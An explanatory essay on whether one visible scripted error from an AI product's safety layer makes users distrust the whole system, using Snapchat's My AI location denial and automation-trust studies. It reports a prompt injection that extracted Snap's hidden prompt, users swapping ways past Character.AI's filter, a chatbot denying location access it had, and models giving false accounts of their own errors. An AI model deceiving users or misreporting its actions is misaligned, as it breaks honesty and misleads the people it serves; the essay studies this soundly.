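# Does one visible scripted error make users distrust everything an AI system says?

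## What a scripted error is and what it is said to do

A scripted error is a statement that an AI product's developer set in advance, or that a rule triggers, and that the user can see is false or out of place. These errors mostly come from a safety layer, which is any part of the product, other than the main model's own answer, that blocks, replaces, redirects or adds to output for safety reasons. The worry is that one such error, even about something small, could make a user doubt everything else the product says, including sound answers that a different component wrote.

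Suppose someone asks a chatbot to suggest a weekend walk and gets a route that starts in Ludlow, the town where they live, although they never typed its name. They ask how the assistant knew, and it replies, "I can't see your location." That seems to contradict the route it suggested, and the user needs no expertise to notice. They then ask how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The claim is that the earlier error will make them distrust the answer to that question too.

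### One question on its way through the product

The model receives instructions from companies as well as what the user types. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, ranked these in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave: fixed root rules at the top, then messages from OpenAI, then messages from the developer who built the application, then the user's own. A higher instruction overrides a lower one. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the other messages exist. In the Ludlow case, a developer message could have included the town, taken from the phone's settings. The user sees nothing at this stage, so the first reply comes as a surprise.

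The next stage is an input classifier, a model that sorts incoming text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Microsoft runs classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm alongside the models it hosts. When a prompt is flagged, the application receives an error code instead of an answer, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks memory, files and web search results besides the latest message, so text that the user never typed can be flagged, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If the classifier flags nothing, the user sees no sign that it ran. In the Ludlow case, a rule about personal data might flag the words "how did you know where I live".

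A router may then send a flagged request to a fallback model, which answers in place of the main one. Anthropic says that Claude users see a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. Other switches have been invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would make one of them visible after AI researchers complained.

If the request reaches the main model, the model either answers or declines in its own words, and the user sees ordinary text in both cases. An output classifier also checks that text. In Microsoft's system, if the filter flags the answer, an application that waits for the complete text usually receives none of it, while one that shows text as it arrives stops partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that in its system for developers, when a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, a fallback model can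 continue from the partial text, so that one reply contains the work of two models. The developer's software receives a marker where the second model takes over, and that software determines whether the user sees one.

When a block has no fallback, someone has to decide what the user sees instead. Microsoft leaves this to the application, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to write their own user-friendly messages. This is one place where a fixed line enters the product, written long before the conversation and without knowing what the model would already have said. "I can't see your location" may even have been true when it was written, before another team gave the model access to the user's town. The user sees it under the same name as the walking route.

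### What counts as a scripted error

A hallucination is a false statement that the model composed itself. Microsoft's filters include an optional check for a similar problem, text that is inaccurate or departs from the source material the user supplied. A scripted error comes from a fixed line written in advance. The line repeats word for word whenever it is triggered, and it is wrong for everyone in the same position, whereas a hallucination may disappear when the user asks again. A developer can also find the fixed line and delete it.

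Some refusals count as scripted errors. Anthropic distinguishes refusals the model writes, which arrive as standard text, from refusals a classifier imposes, which arrive with a code and an explanation. A model that replies "I won't help with that" asserts nothing false, so this is an ordinary refusal. But a classifier's explanation may not fit the request. Anthropic's developer guide includes a sample explanation that the request "could enable cyber harm", and Anthropic warns there that benign security work can trigger this category. Someone who gets that explanation after asking how to protect their own server knows it does not apply. It counts as a scripted error because it is misplaced, even though "could" makes it hard to call false.

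Some fixed messages are unwelcome but accurate. In August 2023 My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, posted an image that looked like a ceiling, then answered every question with the same apology about a technical issue, as reported in B&T's *Snap's My AI Chatbot Goes Rogue & Users FREAK OUT* (2023). Snap, the company behind the app, said the service had suffered an outage, so by its account the apology was true. Quartz nonetheless presented the episode as an instance of AI hallucinating. If a news outlet can treat a stock apology as a hallucination, users are unlikely to tell the two apart reliably.

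### The Snapchat case

My AI had already produced an exchange much like the Ludlow one. In April 2023, as Snap was extending the chatbot to all of its 750 million monthly users, people began posting screenshots in which it denied knowing where they were and then named the nearest McDonald's. *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reported that one set of screenshots had drawn more than a million views and nearly 57,000 likes. The user who posted them wrote that the AI "just tried to gaslight me". Fortune, the reporters' magazine, got similar results in its own conversations with the bot.

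The cause is only partly known. David An, a software developer and mathematics student, extracted the hidden text that Snap placed before each conversation. He used a prompt injection, which is a message crafted to make a model ignore its instructions. The hidden text included the user's city, the local time, and an instruction not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. Whenever An asked the model whether it knew his location, the reply was "I do not have access to your location information".

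Kahn and Robison concluded that Snap seemed to have instructed the chatbot to deny having access. The passages they quote show only an instruction to keep quiet about it, so the model may have produced the denial itself. My AI is therefore a borderline case of scripted error, because Snap's hidden rule shaped the false statement but nobody has shown that Snap wrote it.

Snap first replied that My AI was experimental and could produce incorrect answers. Five days after the article, Snap's *An Explainer* (2023) announced changes to make clear when the chatbot was aware of a user's location. It also stated that My AI had access to a location only if the user had already shared it with Snapchat. The same denial could therefore be true for one user and false for another, depending on a setting, and any other fixed sentence about location would have the same problem. Developers are still working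 on statements of this type. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recorded a new section of the Model Spec headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, objected to the word "gaslight". She told Kahn and Robison that lying requires intent, which chatbots lack, though she still thought it reasonable to expect a chatbot to relay its own privacy settings straightforwardly. Her objection is about the software, but the effect on users depends on how they interpret a false line. If they see it as an integrity violation, a sign that the speaker is willing to mislead, it may do more damage than a plain mistake.

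The case is limited evidence for the larger claim. It shows that ordinary users can notice this kind of contradiction without help, and that at least one blamed "this Snapchat AI" rather than some component of it. Likes and views do not show whether anyone then doubted the bot's recipes or gift ideas, or used it less.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Distrusting an answer is different from not using it. In *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with automatic systems, Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for a chatbot means accepting, checking or ignoring an answer. Trust influences reliance, but so do time pressure, workload, the effort of using the system and people's confidence in their own ability. The user in Ludlow may distrust the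 answer about rice and follow it anyway because it is late and they are hungry.

Researchers often blur this distinction. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticised studies that measure programmers' trust by how often they accept code from an assistant. They noted that many developers adopt these tools despite distrusting their accuracy. People could likewise trust a product less after a scripted error and still rely on it, so researchers can't infer reliance from trust ratings or trust from continued use.

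Baltes and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system rather than the person judging it. Lee and See compare the two in three respects in their account of appropriate trust.

Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a system and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The same idea applied to behaviour is calibrated reliance, which means relying on an answer as much as its chance of being right justifies.

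Resolution is how finely a user's trust reflects differences in an assistant's capability. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time about food storage and 60% of the time about shop opening hours. A user who expects it to be right about 78% of the time on both subjects has the right average, but trusts it too little on food storage and too much on opening hours. They will check food storage answers more than they need to and sometimes go to shops that are closed.

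Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. If the Ludlow user's trust has high functional specificity, the location line makes them trust the product's statements about its own access to data less, but they trust its cooking advice as much as before. If their trust has low functional specificity, the line lowers their trust in the whole system. Someone whose trust has high temporal specificity would revise it again once the developer had corrected the line, as Snap tried to do, while someone whose trust has low temporal specificity would respond only to long-term changes in the product.

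In these terms, the worry about scripted errors is that when functional specificity is low, one bad line leads to disuse of a mostly good product. But a fall in trust may not be a mistake. A user who had believed the assistant too readily might be better calibrated after the Ludlow exchange.

### The claim in four premises

The full claim needs four things to be true:

1. The user sees that the output is wrong.
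2. The user attributes it to the whole system, and not to the part that produced it.
3. Doubt spreads to answers that had nothing to do with the error.
4. The doubt is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to change what the user does.

The location line meets the first premise because the user can see the contradiction on the screen. Many fixed lines would not meet it. If the assistant had never mentioned Ludlow, the same sentence would have been just as false, but the user would have had no reason to question it.

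The second premise concerns attribution, the user's judgement about which part of the system, or which company, produced an output. Blaming the whole product is not obviously a mistake. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, a column on AI systems that act for their users, Alglave (2026) separates the model from the software around it and suggests that trust might come to depend more on the design of the whole system than on the model alone. This gives some support to system-wide trust, the habit of treating several components as one unit, but it is an argument about what deserves trust and includes no data on what users do.

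Attribution and spread can also occur separately. The Ludlow user might blame "the assistant" for the location line and still believe what it says about rice, because kitchen advice seems a different matter from privacy. Or they might know that a filter produced the line and still think less of every answer, because a company careless with one component was probably careless with the rest. So the third premise can hold without the second, though distrust then spreads less directly.

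If some of the premises fail, weaker claims can still be true. If only the first three hold, a scripted error causes a dip in trust that fades before it affects anything the user does. If only the first two hold, the product gets complaints and embarrassing screenshots, but people keep using it for everything else. If only the first holds, users see that the notice is faulty and blame the notice itself. Each of these outcomes could justify rewriting the line, but none of them amounts to distrust of everything the system produces.

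The strong version is hard to meet because it requires users to pass through all four steps. If 70% of users passed each step after passing the one before, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 24% would end up behaving differently. No known experiment has followed the same users through all four steps, so the evidence has to come from studies of one or two steps at a time, many of them on systems that have no safety layer.

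## Whether users can tell a safety layer from the model

When the Ludlow user reads "I can't see your location", they may not realise that anything other than the main model could have produced it. Noticing the safety layer is separate from deciding whether the model, the safety layer or the company is responsible. Someone who has never heard of filters can still blame the company for a bad reply, and so can someone who recognises a filter message, because the company installed the filter. The second premise of the claim is about responsibility, but noticing still matters because people can't blame a component they don't know exists.

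No known study shows people a safety message and asks them which part of the product wrote it. Of the closest studies, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared how people rated different styles of refusal, and *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 123 people in the United States about trust, risk and fairness in chatbots. The evidence on attribution is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from forum posts, chat logs and preference votes. Posts can show that some users think a certain way, but not how many, because only people who care enough to write are counted. Tens of thousands of votes are available, but they don't record why people chose as they did.

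### The cues on the screen

People who talk to the same chatbot every day notice when its style changes, but they have to guess which part of the system caused it. In *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, users often blamed shorter or shallower replies on a model update or tighter censorship. Others saw a change of character. One user of the companion app Replika wrote "My replika isn't his horny self", which the researchers interpreted as an effect of filtering.

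Stock wording is easier to recognise. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) studied Replika's Reddit forum from 2017 to the start of 2021, before large language models were in wide use. They searched for words about faults and intimacy, and the 14,081 matching posts and comments contained "scripted" 1,378 times and "scripted response" 263 times. Some of these users were probably right, since faults could make the app fall back on pre-programmed phrases. But because the sample was selected by keyword, the counts don't show what share of users noticed scripted replies.

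A reply that stops halfway, or disappears after the user has started reading it, is a stronger sign that something other than the model intervened. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a platform where people build and share chatbot characters. Filtering there could cut off a reply midway. Users called the cause "the filter" and traded ways around it, with one asking another, "how did you get it past the filter?" These users clearly distinguished the safety layer from the character. Many also believed that filtering had made the characters less creative, which may or may not have been true.

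An on-screen notice can separate the safety layer from the model even more clearly, because it appears outside the chatbot's own text. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of how users reacted when OpenAI replaced one ChatGPT model with another, includes a comment in Japanese from someone who triggered a red warning, feared a ban and typed a dramatic farewell to the chatbot. Nothing happened, and "we laughed together at the false alarm". The user seems to have seen the warning as a threat from someone with the power to ban them, and the chatbot as a companion facing it with them. This is a single comment that the researchers selected, so it shows only that such a separation is possible.

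### Asking the model

Users can also ask the chatbot what happened. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router that moved emotional conversations to another model. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users were not notified of the switch.

A model has no record of a filter's or router's decision unless the developer adds it to the text the model receives. Without that record, a model asked about the decision will give whatever explanation fits the conversation.

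A developer can easily supply the name of the current model. But Turley also said that the router worked message by message, so a question about an earlier reply could go to a different model from the one that wrote it. Even if the answer correctly named the current model, the user could wrongly conclude that the same model had written the earlier reply.

Erdal's (2025) master's thesis in linguistics, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, shows what can happen when people ask a chatbot to explain its errors. Erdal searched WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to April 2024, and found 24 conversations in which a user recognised an error and pursued it over several turns. The thesis analyses excerpts from six of them in detail. The users corrected the chatbot, tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, proposed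 causes for the error, or complained.

One user received the wrong catalogue number for the asteroid Perdix and asked, "did you hallucinate?" The model denied it and blamed an error in the information provided. When the user asked where that information had been found, the model replied that it had no specific external source, which contradicted its explanation. Another user, trying to get around the restrictions on an iPad, received a series of dead links and asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The model apologised for misleading them in a reply that began "You got me there!", and the user answered, "Dick move dude".

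That confession is no more reliable than the denial. The iPad user's first prompt told the model to make up answers it didn't know, so the model may have been playing along. In a third conversation, after three broken links to a laptop support page, the model suggested that the link "may have changed since I last checked", although it had never checked the link.

Erdal calls this performative accountability, meaning that the model produces something that looks like an explanation, shaped by what the user seems to suspect. Erdal also describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot said that 9791 was not a prime number. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and correctly said that the number was prime. When asked again, it went back to its first answer.

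The WildChat models are now several generations old, and newer ones may give in to users' pressure less easily. But even a newer model can't report a filter's decision if it never received that information. So if the Ludlow user asks, "Did you lie about my location?", the model's answer would be poor evidence of whether it lied or a filter was responsible.

### Three hard cases

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can do so without a separate safety layer, but its refusal can look as though such a layer wrote it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 results. In 77% of cases the model replied without complying. In 2% a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error, and in most of the rest the model complied at least partly. Someone who assumed that every refusal or block came from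 the model would have been right about 97% of the time. The researchers used a developer interface, though, and a consumer app may have more safety layers.

The reason given in a refusal is a poor guide to whether the model or a separate safety layer wrote it. Li and colleagues had another AI model classify the reasons, and its labels matched those of human coders in 72 of 77 test cases. Of the refusals that models wrote, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited policies or guidelines and 1% cited an inability. Models wrote the refusals that mentioned guidelines too, though a user might attribute those to a separate layer. GPT-4o, one of the older models, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and often used wording close to a template, which users could easily mistake for a message written in advance.

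Users can mistake a fixed message for the model's own reply when it is written in the model's voice. In the laptop conversation that Erdal analysed, the model declined to read a manual with a sentence that included "as an AI language model I do not have access". The user replied "Got it" and moved on. If a developer had stored that sentence as a fixed message, the user would have seen no difference.

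Wester and colleagues' 2024 study, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, found that people often judged brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than denials that informed or redirected them, according to Li and colleagues' summary. That finding is about how people experience a denial, and it dates from a period when wording like that in the study's title was common. Models have since changed their style, and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues tested almost never apologised when refusing. An old fixed line that begins "I'm sorry" might now stand out from the text around it, but only to a user who knows how the current model writes.

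A silent switch of model may leave no stock phrase, deleted text or notice, so users would have only the writing style to go on. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested whether software could detect a switch from style by training classifiers to recognise a model's replies, then having a second model take over partway through a conversation. When Haiku replaced Sonnet, another Anthropic model, the classifiers detected 54% of Haiku's replies, compared with 87% when Haiku had written the whole conversation. When DeepSeek replaced Sonnet, detection fell from 97% to 72%. The title suggests this is because the second model picks up the style of the conversation it joins.

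When DeepSeek replaced a different model, Sol, one classifier's detection rate fell only from 98% to 92%. Training the classifiers on examples of handovers helped little with Haiku, raising detection from 54% to 62%. The classifiers had samples of the original model's writing to learn from, and they wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of genuine replies. Human readers might do better than this software when the tone changes sharply, or worse when the reply is short. In the ChatGPT case, one user's write-up, lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, cites telemetry (technical data about how the app was running) as confirmation of the switch, but most users would never look at that data.

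### Whom users hold responsible

Even users who know how a product works disagree about who is to blame for unwanted replies. Kieserman and colleagues found that some posters on Character.AI's forums blamed the platform's developers, some blamed the character's creator, and others blamed the user in the conversation or earlier users they thought the bots had learned from. Some creators accepted the blame and took their characters offline to rework them, while others added disclaimers saying they did not fully control what a character might say. Most chatbots have no such creators, so these findings may overstate how divided users of an ordinary assistant would be.

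Earlier research that Kieserman and colleagues review suggests that whom people blame for a chatbot's harmful replies depends on the setting. People may treat a customer-support chatbot's harmful replies as bad service by the company. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay became notorious, some of the public discussion shifted blame from the company to the bot or to the users who had provoked it. In *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), users of AI companions often attributed discriminatory remarks to training data, flawed design or the developers' biases rather than to any intent on the companion's part.

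Complaints about ChatGPT also vary in what they blame. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases Reddit posts, including one by a user who had chosen a model and complained that "it ignores me and uses whatever it feels like". This user may well have been describing a router, but blamed a single "it". Another user blamed the safety measures, writing that "the new safety updates are blocking conversations I've had safely for months". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* covers customers who accused the company itself of switching models in secret, and quotes a subscriber who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

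Some users trust one component of an AI system but resent the company that controls it. When OpenAI moved to withdraw GPT-4o, some users campaigned to keep it. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the campaign's posts by theme, and one theme was routing and safety mechanisms. Two others, experiences with GPT-4o and the company's response, together made up 17,335 posts, or 30% of those that could be coded. Campaigners who can tell models apart by name are not typical users, but they show that distrust does not always spread to the whole system.

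People who are less interested in how an assistant works may be more likely to assume that it means whatever appears under its name. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to look for problems in a chatbot's replies. Across 551 conversations, participants' trust generally rose, whether or not they found problems. The researchers thought this was probably because people treat outputs as deliberate and reasoned, and judge them by surface cues such as usefulness. If so, a user would probably read a scripted line as the assistant's considered statement. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were looking for bias and other faults, not for the source of a message.

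The reason given in a refusal message may also affect whom users blame. Li and colleagues suggest, based on research into how people refuse one another, that a speaker who claims to be unable to help takes the blame, one who cites a rule shifts it to an outside authority, and one who objects on moral grounds puts it on the person who asked. They did not test this on users.

The largest body of evidence on how people react to different reasons for refusing comes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier to separate ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to live gold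 prices. The classifier was right 88% of the time on held-out examples.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. The gap between the two kinds of refusal remained when the other model gave an ordinary answer, with technical refusals winning 13% of the time and ethical ones 4%. After allowing for the models and for the length and relevance of the replies, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

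Users react differently to "I can't" and "I won't". Pasch suggests that they accept "I can't" as a limitation but see "I won't" as overcautious or patronising. But he notes that the votes don't show why people chose as they did, and the two kinds of refusal also tend to follow different requests. The votes also don't show whom users held responsible. Pasch sorted refusals by the reason given, so a filter's message and a model's own refusal would count as the same kind if the reason was the same.

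Refusals also did better when they suited the request. An automated moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. Many of the unflagged prompts were harmless, such as requests for jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Both kinds of refusal did badly, but the difference fits the idea that a misplaced safety message does more harm than a well-placed one.

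By Pasch's definitions, "I can't see your location" would be a technical refusal, the kind that users penalised less. But he included only single-prompt conversations, so none of the refusals he counted could contradict an earlier reply. The Ludlow user, by contrast, gets the refusal just after seeing a walking route that starts in their own town.

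## How the failure of one component affects trust in the others

Even if the Ludlow user realises that a separate component wrote "I can't see your location", they might still trust the main model less when it answers their question about rice. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run similar experiments in which people work with several automated aids and one of them fails. None of these experiments used a chatbot or a safety layer, so the evidence is indirect, but they are the closest parallel to a faulty filter beside a working model because the researchers know that the other aids work properly and can measure whether people trust them less anyway.

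Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe two trust strategies. When adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the lane-keeping and collision warnings, though neither has failed. Lopez and colleagues count any effect on trust in the other components as system-wide trust, even one much smaller than the effect on the faulty component, so a finding of system-wide trust doesn't mean that people trust all the components equally.

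People can judge components separately only if they see the system as having more than one. According to Lopez and colleagues, whether they do depends on what the interface shows and what they learn by using it, not on how complicated the software is. Adaptive cruise control may run on many algorithms, but drivers treat it as one thing. Users could see a chatbot with a classifier, a router and two models the same way.

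### Gauges and false alarms

Lee and Moray ran the early experiments on trust in automation. Their participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to run automatically. One subsystem sometimes failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. Participants' trust was component-specific, meaning that it could change for one subsystem without changing for the others.

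Later studies found instead that one unreliable component can lower trust in the others. In an experiment that Keller and Rice published in 2010, participants flew a simulated drone while automated aids helped them check two gauges for faults. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that an unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect.

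In the two-aid experiment, the faulty aid made up half the system, so Rice and Geels used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and dropped the flying task. Winter, Rice and Reid report in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* that the faulty aid still lowered trust in the others, even when participants had accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), another report on a four-gauge task, found that information and feedback improved performance overall. But how often participants agreed with each aid still suggested that they largely trusted the aids as a single system. If chatbot users react in the same way, a help page explaining that a filter wrote the faulty message would not fully protect their trust in the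 model.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) extended the research to eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid still changed how participants responded to the perfect ones, whether it raised false alarms or missed real faults. False alarms had the larger effect, both on participants' willingness to act on the other aids' warnings and on their willingness to assume that all was well when those aids were silent. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported the same pattern in a journal article that year.

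Users see a filter's false alarm when it blocks their harmless question, but most never find out when it misses a harmful request. The filter errors they notice are therefore mostly false alarms, whose effect on trust spread further than that of misses in the gauge studies. The location line is not exactly a false alarm, but a rule that wrongly flagged an innocent question could have triggered it.

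When one faulty aid reduces trust in the reliable ones, that trust usually falls by less than trust in the faulty aid. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave participants feedback on every component in a drone task. Participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) found that participants in a simulated search of an office building adjusted their trust to each of two teammates' actual reliability, but that one teammate's reliability also biased their view of the other. The size and even the direction of this bias depended on whether participants believed the teammates were two people, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots.

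The Ludlow user could therefore know that the assistant is least reliable about location and still trust its answer about rice a little less than before. Even a partial loss of trust in the other components can hurt performance. Bean, Rice and Keller found in 2011 that when people trusted a system as a whole, rather than judging each component separately, they performed worse with every component, including the reliable ones.

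The faulty component fails more often in the gauge studies than in the chatbot case. Participants using an aid that is 70% reliable see it fail repeatedly, whereas the worry about scripted errors is that a single one is enough to make users distrust everything the system says.

### One failure on an aeroplane or in a car

Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, an alarm sounds, the oxygen masks drop, and the pilot explains that the automation behind the masks has failed and there is no emergency. In the other version, nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind five devices, from −3 for extreme distrust to +3 for extreme trust. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings to the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens as well as to the masks. In most cases, the difference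 was nearly as large as it was for the masks.

Rice and colleagues repeated the study with 94 people in the United States and found that distrust spread there too. They then gave another 120 people a story in which a rental car's low-fuel light comes on, but the driver stops and finds the tank almost full. This is more like a scripted error, because the driver can see that a fixed message is wrong and nothing frightening has happened. Participants who read it also had less trust in the car's cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

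Distrust can also spread from machines to people. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice described the mask failure to 392 people, half in India and half in the United States. They asked how much participants trusted the same five devices, as well as the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Trust in the staff fell too, including trust in the chief executive, whom passengers may hold responsible for the airline's attitude to safety. A chatbot user who trusts the company less after seeing a faulty notice would be reacting in the same way.

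Mehta and Rice also asked participants how the story made them feel. Americans who read about an uneventful flight gave an average rating of 1.16, and those who read about the failure gave −1.30. In India, the averages were 1.03 and −0.51. Among Americans, these feelings statistically accounted for the link between the failure and lower trust. Among Indians, they accounted for the loss of trust in people but only partly for the loss of trust in devices.

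Rice and colleagues tested about a dozen personal characteristics, including age, income and knowledge of automation. Only one, how negatively people felt when automated devices fail, predicted how much trust they lost in the devices that had not failed. It explained 21% of the variation in the flight study and 18% in the car study. But participants reported these feelings after reading the story and rating their trust, so their answers may partly reflect annoyance at the failure they had just imagined. If feelings do drive the spread of distrust, an error that irritates or insults the user should reduce trust more than one that doesn't.

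A similar pattern appears among AI agents, where feelings are a less obvious explanation. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) examined how AI models check one another's work in a team. After one component failed, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models also re-checked components that had never failed. Failures close together produced far more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. Checking more widely after a failure could simply be a cautious way to handle risk, though the samples were small and the findings may not apply to people.

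A passenger could reasonably take the masks' failure as a sign of poor maintenance, since the same airline maintains the other devices, although Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" to connect them. The studies may still overstate how far distrust spreads in practice. Participants had never flown on the imaginary plane, so the failed masks were their only evidence about its flaps. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can weigh one error against its earlier answers.

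Distrust may also spread more between parts that people think are closely related, although participants in the airline and car studies were not asked about this. If so, the location line should reduce trust most in the assistant's other statements about personal data, and less in its cooking advice.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would judge components separately if each had its own voice. They used a simulated smart home, which is closer to a consumer chatbot than a cockpit is. The 82 student participants set the lights in four rooms through a phone app simulated on a computer. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or leave the job to a voice assistant, which then reported whether it had succeeded. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name, voice and room.

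All four lighting components worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room component was only 60% reliable, while the other three stayed at 100%. When it failed, the assistant said, "I was not able to correctly adjust the lights in the living room." The students rated their trust in each component from 0 to 100 after the first 12 trials and again at the end. These were the average ratings:

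| Component | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room, and the small changes elsewhere were not statistically significant. With one voice, trust changed for every component, but it rose for the three that still worked. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a single voice makes distrust spread, although it does suggest that the number of voices affects whether people judge components separately.

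Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because the students changed their opinion of three components whose performance had not changed. The rise may come from contrast, with a working component looking better beside a faulty one. They note that Ross found a similar effect.

The researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that the students were still learning how good the working components were. The first ratings were low for components that had never failed. Students had seen the assistant for each room work only about four times, because they had used it in about a third of the first 12 trials. But the four-voice group also saw the working components succeed many more times in the second part, and its ratings did not rise. No group used perfect components throughout, so the experiment can't separate learning from contrast.

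The one-voice group's trust was arguably better calibrated. The three working components never failed, and this group finished with an average trust of about 65 in them, compared with 42 in the four-voice group. Users can judge each component separately and still trust it too much or too little.

The number of voices had less effect on behaviour. Students in both groups used the living-room component less after it became unreliable, and it was the only component whose use fell significantly. Use of the working components rose from about 34% to 51% of trials in the one-voice group and hardly changed in the four-voice group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

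The students were under no time pressure, faced no penalty for mistakes and could easily do the task by hand. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people in these conditions can judge each component separately, whereas people with a heavy workload may have to accept or doubt the whole system. Most people who use a chatbot at home are probably more like the students. But the assistant in this experiment admitted its failures, while the one in the Ludlow case denies something that the user can see.

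Making components look different may not be enough to keep users' trust in them separate. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, participants identified targets with the help of four drones, which looked alike for half of the participants and differed in colour, wing shape and size for the other half. Both groups showed system-wide trust, both in their ratings and in how often they followed the drones' advice. Lopez and colleagues think that participants noticed the differences but still saw each one as just another drone. A name and a voice may be more effective because they suggest a separate agent. If so, showing a safety notice in a different colour might do little to protect trust in the model, but giving it a separate voice might do more.

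Users' experience may matter more than the components' appearance. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones at a time in a cockpit simulator. One drone was unreliable in four of the six flights, but this did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and capabilities made no clear difference. With only 13 pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a small drop in trust, and Lyons said the result needed replication.

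Lee and Moray's studies also gave participants more practice than most studies do, because they ran over several days. Lopez and colleagues found only three multi-day studies, and all three are among the few with evidence of component-specific trust. Regular chatbot users might likewise learn which parts to trust, but only if they can see which part produced each output.

### From one AI system to another

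Distrust can also spread to AI systems outside the product that failed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on mistakes in government services. In one study, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of home care after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

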